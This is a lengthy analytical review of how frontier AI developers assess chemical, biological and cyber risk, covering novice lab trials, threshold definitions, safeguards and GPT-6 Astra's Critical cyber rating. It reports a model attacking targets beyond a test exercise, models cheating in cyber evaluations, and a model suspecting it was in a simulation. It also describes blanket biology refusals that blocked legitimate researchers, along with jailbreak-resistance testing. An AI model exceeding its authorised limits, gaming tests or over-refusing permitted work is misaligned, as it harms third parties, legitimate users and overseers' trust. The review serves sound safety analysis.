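The adjusted verdict looks more plausible. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, for a raw score of 63.33%. OpenAI's adjusted score of 90% credits it with 16 more that it had refused or not fully answered. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach the threshold, so it would have had to know 10 of those 16. It got 86% of the other 44 right, so unless those 16 were much harder, it probably had the knowledge to clear the threshold. Its refusals are a safeguard, and they are weak evidence of what an attacker could get from the model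 by defeating them.

The refusals also make it hard to compare Astra with earlier models. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often. It says Astra's adjusted tacit-knowledge score is similar to those of past models. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have saturated them.

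ProtocolQA is the exception. Astra did worse than the leading experts at repairing well-known published procedures, but better than them at repairing unpublished ones. We would expect the opposite from a model that mainly recalls what it has read. The two tests used different, small groups of experts, so the result may be partly because one group set a higher standard.

None of the four tests measures whether a novice could ask the right question, spot a wrong answer and then do the work by hand.

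### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testing this requires putting novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, short or limited to ten or fewer participants. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

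The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five safe tasks that together stood in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got safety training but no scientific instruction, had to work out which materials they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked.

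The AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered their main measure, completion of three core tasks, in advance.

Only nine people completed all three, four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters, having no effect, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

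AI users did better on other measures. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

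Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI raises a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure. Still, it suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely for those models and users.

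The result surprised people who follow the subject. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected about 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. METR reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after learning the outcome.

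### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

The trial is good evidence that a model can beat experts on a test without turning a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, but much weaker evidence that AI gives novices no help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were much lower, which they calculate left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

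AI's benefit to novices is much clearer on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, but on most of the sets the AI alone did better than novices using it, so the novices evidently didn't make full use of the model's ability.

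The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for the group with AI as for the group with the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the AI group did. AISI checked selected plans in a laboratory, but a novice would still have to carry out the plan.

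Tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words, may explain the difference. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches more than reading about it. AI users also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models may not make novices much more dangerous.

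A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice was also an important obstacle. Working with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, the researchers reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method, decisions that a model could help with entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants appeared to have chosen the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which seemed to show a lack of hands-on skill.

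The notebooks showed that many of the 56 people had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. The 12 successes amount to 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, and handle poorly written questions better.

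The 41% figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do with good advice. The people who chose the right materials may have been more careful or more able than the others, and the researchers acknowledge that those who chose the wrong ones might have failed later anyway. But the analysis still makes the trial less reassuring, because each new model gives better advice, even if it may not make up for a lack of hands-on skill.

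Other researchers had already questioned how much inexperience protects against misuse. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that existing models could already guide motivated users. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) drew on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly fits that view, since more than half of the internet group kept cells growing, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence.

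The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. As in other uplift trials, participants did not have to find a laboratory or materials. They also worked on separate tasks, which an attacker would have to join together. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker could take longer and learn to use the models better.

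The models in the trial are more than a year older than Astra, so the trial cannot settle whether Astra is over the threshold. There is little newer laboratory evidence. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. Without the number of participants or the size of the effect, outsiders can't tell whether this contradicts the Active Site result. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

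Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, so METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate of the cost of one leading set of biology questions. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the work took a team of four more than a year. METR gives a 15-percentage-point gain as an example of a result that would have clearer policy implications.

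### Safeguards against novice misuse

A model that reaches this threshold can still go on general release, but with restrictions on dangerous biology and chemistry. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained using written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, can get exemptions because they may need answers that the filters would block. Anthropic also hires people to attack its defences, runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting ways around them, and gathers intelligence about actual attempts at misuse.

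Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that their models do not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to show that it is hard to bypass their safeguards reliably and for long.

Safeguards have improved, but UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. It also found that, for some types of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the safeguards on one model as on another released six months earlier. That extra effort is valuable because a novice in biology may well be a novice at defeating safeguards too. The protection disappears if someone more skilled publishes a working method, so developers have to keep looking for new methods of attack after release.

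Companies also have to stop people from stealing the model. ASL-2 security is meant to stop opportunistic thieves, while ASL-3 is meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that one ASL-3 measure limits how much data can leave Anthropic's systems. Model weights are very large files, so this limit makes it harder to take a complete copy.

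Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for its threshold. This is RAND's SL2 plus measures such as background checks and round-the-clock monitoring to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google reasons that the people who would gain the most help with weapons are unlikely to be capable thieves. That is probably true, but a skilled group could steal the weights and publish them for attackers to use. Google warns that a leak could be highly damaging.

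Vetted access can also let a company share a model before a general release. Axios reports that Google is expanding access to its models for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners, which it classes as "low-risk" restricted releases. Google's framework lets it skip the full capability assessment for such a release if it judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model were over the threshold. For a general release of a model that has reached the critical level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough. Google's own governance body decides whether to accept the safety case. If a model over the threshold poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, Google "aims" to share information with governments.

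### Models that anyone can download

Most of these protections depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. They don't restrict someone who steals the model's weights or downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open and closed models on the use of specialised biology software. The leading closed models often refused tasks with viral proteins, or external filters blocked the tasks.

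UK AISI estimates, based on outside data, that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If the gap is similar in biology, open models matched Claude Opus 4 between September 2025 and January 2026. A level of ability that Anthropic thought required strong safeguards would then have become available without them in well under a year. This would not prove that open models can help a novice make a weapon, because Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could.

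OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, so a model can reach High even if a free model already offers the same help. Google's baseline is also fixed, but when Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. A capable open model can therefore reduce the safeguards Google considers necessary without changing the threshold. Google's rules also let it publish the weights of a model over the threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

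The timing of evidence matters more for open models. METR's plan for two trials a year depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial shows more danger than expected, so METR accepts that the plan does not work for irreversible releases. The developer of an open model would need convincing evidence of how much the model helps novices before publishing it, and the only large public trial took eight weeks after long preparation. Once the weights are public, prevention depends mainly on obstacles outside the model, such as controls on dangerous materials and the need for a suitable laboratory.

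## Designing new chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each set a second, higher threshold for models that could help create a weapon nobody has made before. By November 2026, neither company had concluded that any of its models had crossed it. But in June, Anthropic called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### Why new weapons have a higher threshold

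Inventing a weapon takes original research, and a beginner could do little with a model's help on such research. The people who could use that help are trained scientists with money and a laboratory, including some who work for governments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". That wording does not establish what the scientists intended, but the case means that developers have to plan for expert users as well as novices.

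A new agent could also do more damage than a known one. OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to make a new agent as severe as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards". Much of the existing protection depends on knowing the agent in advance, because vaccines, treatments and detectors usually target particular agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons, but its inspectors rely on lists of chemicals. Member states first changed those lists in 2019, the year after an attack in England with a nerve agent that was not on them.

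A new weapon isn't necessarily worse than an old one. Its designers can't be sure it works without testing it, and many designs would probably fail. Far fewer people could use AI's help to design new weapons than to make known ones, so companies reasonably expect the danger from novices to come first. But one successful new weapon could do far more harm, so the risk may still be large even if few people are capable of designing one.

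### How Anthropic and OpenAI define the threshold

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, whose absence now limits the development of new weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could do everything from designing an agent to deploying it without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top programmes, there might be a few hundred such specialists in the world, and the baseline for comparison could be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must have the potential for consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

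Anthropic's earlier threshold was easier to meet. Added in March 2025, it covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic revised the threshold again on 26 May 2026, saying the new version would better track the threat it was concerned about. The next month, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, even though it thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Based on that finding, Mythos 5 might well have crossed the 2025 threshold.

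A good argument for the new wording is that testers can at least check whether a team with the model does as well as a team with the specialist, whereas "substantially" could mean almost anything. But a model can make a weapons programme more dangerous without replacing anyone, for example by doubling the output of a specialist the programme already employs. The requirement to cover the whole route to a weapon creates a similar gap, because a team may need help with only one stage.

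A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in either of two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most serious class. Or, if connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The second route includes known agents that governments already regulate, because full automation would remove the need for skilled people. Enabling an expert sounds easier than replacing one, so a model could plausibly reach OpenAI's Critical level before it crossed Anthropic's threshold.

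### New chemicals

Both thresholds cover chemical weapons in principle, but neither suits them well. A chemical doesn't multiply or spread the way an infection does, so an attacker would need an enormous quantity to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19. OpenAI's automation route to Critical mentions only biological threats, and its example for the other route is also biological. A new chemical that could kill 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's general definition of severe harm, but a model that designed it might not cross the higher threshold at either company.

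The best-known evidence on chemical design comes from a small drug-discovery company rather than a frontier developer. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company examined its software's potential for misuse for a conference on weapons control. In under six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and many appeared to be new.

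The experiment showed that software for finding medicines can also search for poisons. Its results included known agents, which suggests that the predictions had some value. However, the researchers did not make any of the molecules or assess whether anyone could. Some candidates might be unstable, impossible to produce or much less toxic than predicted. An attacker with a list of 40,000 candidates would still have to choose one, make it and find out whether it worked.

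Later research has brought AI closer to production. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, connected GPT-4 to automated laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out reactions that chemists already knew. The work had a peaceful purpose and did not involve inventing anything toxic. The earlier system proposed new molecules and this one carried out known reactions, but neither study shows that a model can handle the whole process of designing and producing a weapon.

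Developers have published little about whether today's frontier models can design new chemical weapons. OpenAI tests biology first because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results to judge the whole chemical and biological category. All ten tests in Astra's system card, including two that OpenAI is retiring, concern biology. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on chemical risk, but the individual trials it lists are in biology.

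Biology scores are a weak indicator of a model's abilities in chemistry, because abilities don't always rise together even within biology. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest SecureBio has recorded on that test, but it scored 61.6% on another biology test, down from 67.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This approach therefore leaves several abilities unmeasured. A model could get better at predicting toxicity, designing small molecules or planning their production without any change in its biology scores. OpenAI applies safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons once a model reaches High, but the biology scores don't show when those safeguards are no longer enough for chemical weapons.

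### OpenAI's four tests of biological design

OpenAI hypothesizes that the main obstacles at the Critical level include having original ideas and designing new pathogens. Its four current tests cover only design, and they test it indirectly by having Astra predict the results of real laboratory experiments. The table gives the better score where OpenAI reports scores for both the ordinary model and the helpful-only version.

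| What the model predicts | Measure | Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | Rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect the function of a human protein | Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which viruses can enter which animals' cells | Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria and its host evolve together | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

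Astra missed all four thresholds, so OpenAI kept it at High. It came closest on the virus-shell test, but its score was practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. The clearest progress was in protein function, where the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40. Two more gains of that size would bring a model to the threshold. On cell entry, Astra scored 0.45, only slightly above its predecessor's 0.43.

The fourth score, negative log-likelihood, penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that then happened. If OpenAI averages the score over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the gap of 3.18 means that a model at the threshold would typically give the mutations that occurred about 24 times (e^3.18) the probability that Astra did.

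The thresholds are precise numbers, but they rest largely on expert judgment. For the last three tests, OpenAI combined internal discussion with a survey of 14 outside experts. For the mutation test, it also used a statistical baseline built from mutations seen in other runs of the experiment. It based the virus-shell threshold on internal and outside expert advice. Surveying experts is sensible when nobody has seen a model cross the threshold, but the experts had to judge how good a harmless prediction must be before it suggests a dangerous ability. No experiment has shown that an R² of 0.60 marks that point.

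OpenAI justifies using harmless tasks by arguing that they should be easier than designing a weapon. In the protein test, for example, Astra received about half of the measurements and had to predict the rest. A model that can't do this probably can't solve an open-ended design problem either. The argument is weaker for a team with a good laboratory, which could make up for poor predictions by testing many candidates. The tests also provide little evidence about the second route to Critical, in which a model runs the whole process itself.

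Two older tests that OpenAI is retiring show how easily a proxy can go wrong. In one, the protein-binding test, a software label revealed that only one of five candidates worked. A model that knew this and guessed at random would be right about 20% of the time, against a threshold of 30%. Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, so the leak did not produce a false alarm, but it could have brought a later model close to the threshold without any improvement in biology.

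In the other test, models had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to particular proteins. Astra beat a freely available design tool in 11.27% of tasks, far below the threshold of 90%. Because other AI models scored the designs, a better score might have meant that Astra had learned more biology or that it had learned to reproduce those models' mistakes. OpenAI's three new tests use unpublished laboratory measurements instead.

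### Anthropic's judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic puts more weight on tests of people working with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of one such exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. The exercise had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help, and graders then assessed the teams' reports.

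Mythos 5.2 saved participants a lot of time. Graders estimated that the reports written with it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for those written with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report in this exercise or earlier ones had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and treated minor variations on existing work as new. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

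These results support the conclusion, because the threshold is whether a model can replace a specialist rather than save time. Specialists are valuable largely because they know which ideas are new and which would work, and the model was poor at judging both. A team of experts on these viruses also wrote the highest-rated report, which suggests that expertise still mattered. But the exercise may understate what the model can do, since teams reported significant problems with the software and tools around it.

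Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold, but doubts the method. Scores rise a little with each model, and Anthropic has not made clear how high a score would cross the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, suddenly making them much more useful, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

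The objection is strong because comparing each model with the last is a poor way to detect a sudden change. Anthropic could reduce the problem by naming a result in advance, such as a feasibility score of 7 out of 10 from a team with no specialist. This would make a jump harder to explain away, though it would not predict one. Anthropic might reply that a fixed score could become outdated, which is why, in 2024, it stopped specifying tests in advance.

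These exercises are also slow to run. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the decision on the previous model, highlights Anthropic's heavy dependence on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Anthropic released three Mythos models between June and November and acknowledged "some uncertainty" in its judgment on the second.

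### Safeguards and outside oversight

Expert users are harder to screen than novices because their questions look like ordinary research. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, explaining that sophisticated users know how to disguise dangerous work. The restriction also shut out legitimate biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology.

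Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Vetting lets useful research continue, but it works less well against a state, which can place a weapons scientist in a respectable institute. A company would need to keep monitoring users after approving them, and would probably need help from governments that know more about foreign weapons programmes.

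OpenAI and Anthropic plan different responses if a model crosses their thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and to contribute to pandemic preparedness. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. Its policy doesn't require a pause at this threshold, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

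Crossing this threshold also does not oblige Anthropic to get an outside review. Its policy requires one only when a model has crossed the separate threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version of its risk report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. But a company has especially good reasons to withhold details about biological weapons, so outsiders will often be unable to check its conclusion from public documents.

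A model that could replace a leading weapons specialist would justify stricter governance. Reviewers with security clearance could see the full evidence before release, and a government could confirm that the model's weights were secure against other states. Anthropic's recommendations are similar. It suggests that third parties should decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is good enough. It also recommends basing security on the strongest likely attackers not bound by any credible system of rules, so protection against criminals would not be enough if those attackers included a hostile state.

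### Specialised design models

Many of the AI models that design proteins, genes or drugs are trained on molecular data and cannot hold a conversation, but they can outperform a general model on a narrow task. Frontier companies' thresholds do not bind the universities, non-profits and small firms that make many of these models. Those thresholds also would not have covered the drug-discovery software in Urbina and colleagues' experiment.

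California's law on frontier AI also does not cover specialized biological models. It applies only to models that developers train with more than 10^26 operations for a broad range of uses. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model, took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered a model of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

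Some developers add safeguards voluntarily. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This reduces what the model can do in the most dangerous area without restricting most research. But the model's weights are public, so its developers can't prevent others from training it further.

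General models make it harder to treat the two kinds separately. In the mutation test, OpenAI gave Astra access to several specialised biology models because a capable user would have them. SecureBio also tested whether agents could rebuild biological AI models from published papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance on six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Withholding a specialised model therefore offers less protection if its developers have published enough for a general model to recreate most of its performance.

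A lower compute threshold for biological models would cover the largest ones, but it would also burden academic groups whose work poses little danger and miss small models trained on especially sensitive data. A capability threshold would be better targeted, provided that someone pays for the testing. Governments can also protect the later steps, such as by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. This screening needs testing against AI too. On SecureBio's test of how well models can evade it, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.728, barely above its predecessor's 0.726. It also gave the first answer to earn full marks on both criteria, although SecureBio's experts doubted it would be efficient or reliable in practice.

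## Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws

By November 2026, only one model from OpenAI or Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the higher threshold for cyberattack, and none had crossed the equivalent for weapons. Astra can find zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and develop exploits (working ways to use a flaw against a system). OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was at its Critical level and released the model two days later.

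Attackers prize zero-days because no patch exists for them. Makers of browsers and operating systems therefore add layers of defence so that a single flaw rarely gives an attacker control. Getting through usually takes several flaws and a lot of expert work, so few groups can do it. A model that could do this work would remove that limit. It would also help defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Far more people have a legitimate reason to look for software flaws than to design a new pathogen, because every software company has reason to check its own products.

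### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if OpenAI finds that it can do either of these things:

- find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention
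- devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal

The High and Critical thresholds differ mainly in how well defended the target is. A criminal group with a High model could carry out many more of the attacks it already knows. With a Critical model, it could break into systems that it previously could not breach, however often it tried. OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no test for "hardened", and both words turned out to matter for Astra.

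OpenAI considers three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether the model reduces the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It also considers attacks the model might start unprompted.

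OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, only seven months before its first Critical model. Outside measurements also show rapid progress. The UK's AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released in the spring, then did much better than even the faster trend implied.

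### Four weeks from warning to release

After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and halted workloads that fell short of new security requirements. It also said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

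OpenAI at first did not rule out that Astra had the capability, but by 1 September it believed that Astra did. When it announced this, OpenAI also said Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release under its framework. It had delayed parts of the model's development for several weeks, and had separately paused some training after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI put Astra on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice, but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

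### Evidence for the Critical designation

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to develop an exploit for the unfixed version. OpenAI combined the results of five attempts at each flaw, so the perfect score doesn't mean every attempt worked. The score is also weak evidence of the ability to find unknown flaws, since the model starts with a known one.

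A model may also have memorized published attacks on old flaws, so OpenAI's newer version of the test is more informative. It uses 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra gained control of the software much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. These discoveries are better evidence for the Critical threshold than the score, because nobody had told the model about the flaws.

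Cyber tests also need to check how a model succeeded. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In ExploitGym, a public set of 869 known flaws, a success counts only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym as well.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench comes closer to the threshold. It has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally to run code, read files and control network traffic. All but one involve zero-days. Astra succeeded at ten and GPT-5.6 Sol at one. OpenAI says further barriers surround this software, so its security doesn't depend on the software alone. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't rely on a single layer of software to contain a model like Astra.

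The most direct evidence comes from supervised trials on a browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened against attack. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools. They monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents.

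Astra first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several zero-days and used them to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the software's makers but not named the products.

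OpenAI had evidence from only two targets, not "many", so it had to infer how Astra would perform against other hardened systems. The inference is reasonable because browsers and operating systems are different kinds of software, skilled people have searched both for flaws for decades, and Astra needed no expert guidance with either. OpenAI's summary of its finding follows the first of its two definitions of Critical, which covers discovering and exploiting flaws. OpenAI has published less evidence that Astra meets the second, which covers a complete attack using a new strategy.

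### Tests by Irregular and the UK government

Irregular also tested Astra on real software and devices, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The table shows the success rates by predicted difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
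| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so people's predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to the models' performance. Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server, and another that let a phone app change text messages it only had permission to read.

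However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the challenge that Astra solved, Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw. Irregular's finding appears to conflict with OpenAI's results. But Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI let it use the web, and the two may also mean different things by "hardened".

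Astra might have stayed at High if OpenAI had relied only on Irregular's evidence. OpenAI was right to give more weight to its own successes, since failures elsewhere may reflect the test conditions. But the disagreement makes it harder for outsiders to predict which future models will count as Critical.

Irregular's results also show uneven progress on the skills needed for a complete attack. Astra's average success rate on long, multi-stage scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate on avoiding detection was 52%, about the same as Sol's 51%. An attacker that can break in but gets caught about half the time is still dangerous, though less so in a long operation against a well-monitored network.

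AISI's tests in Astra's system card measure the model's behavior rather than its capability. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

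This matters for a Critical model because it could cause a serious attack without a malicious user. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so the figures may overstate what it would do in the real world, but they do suggest that clear instructions help a great deal. In September, AISI said Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests had found that Astra stayed within its authorised limits more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model can improve in the situations its developer tests and get worse in others.

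### Safeguards during development and at release

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards even before it decides to release a model, because an attacker could steal the unreleased model and the model could misbehave inside the company. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, tightened access to them and isolated the systems where it tested the model. Monitors now check every internal use in which Astra has tools, and they can alert staff who can stop the work. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then go through a period of limited use before more employees got it as a coding agent.

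For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts with AI attackers instructed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to test whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

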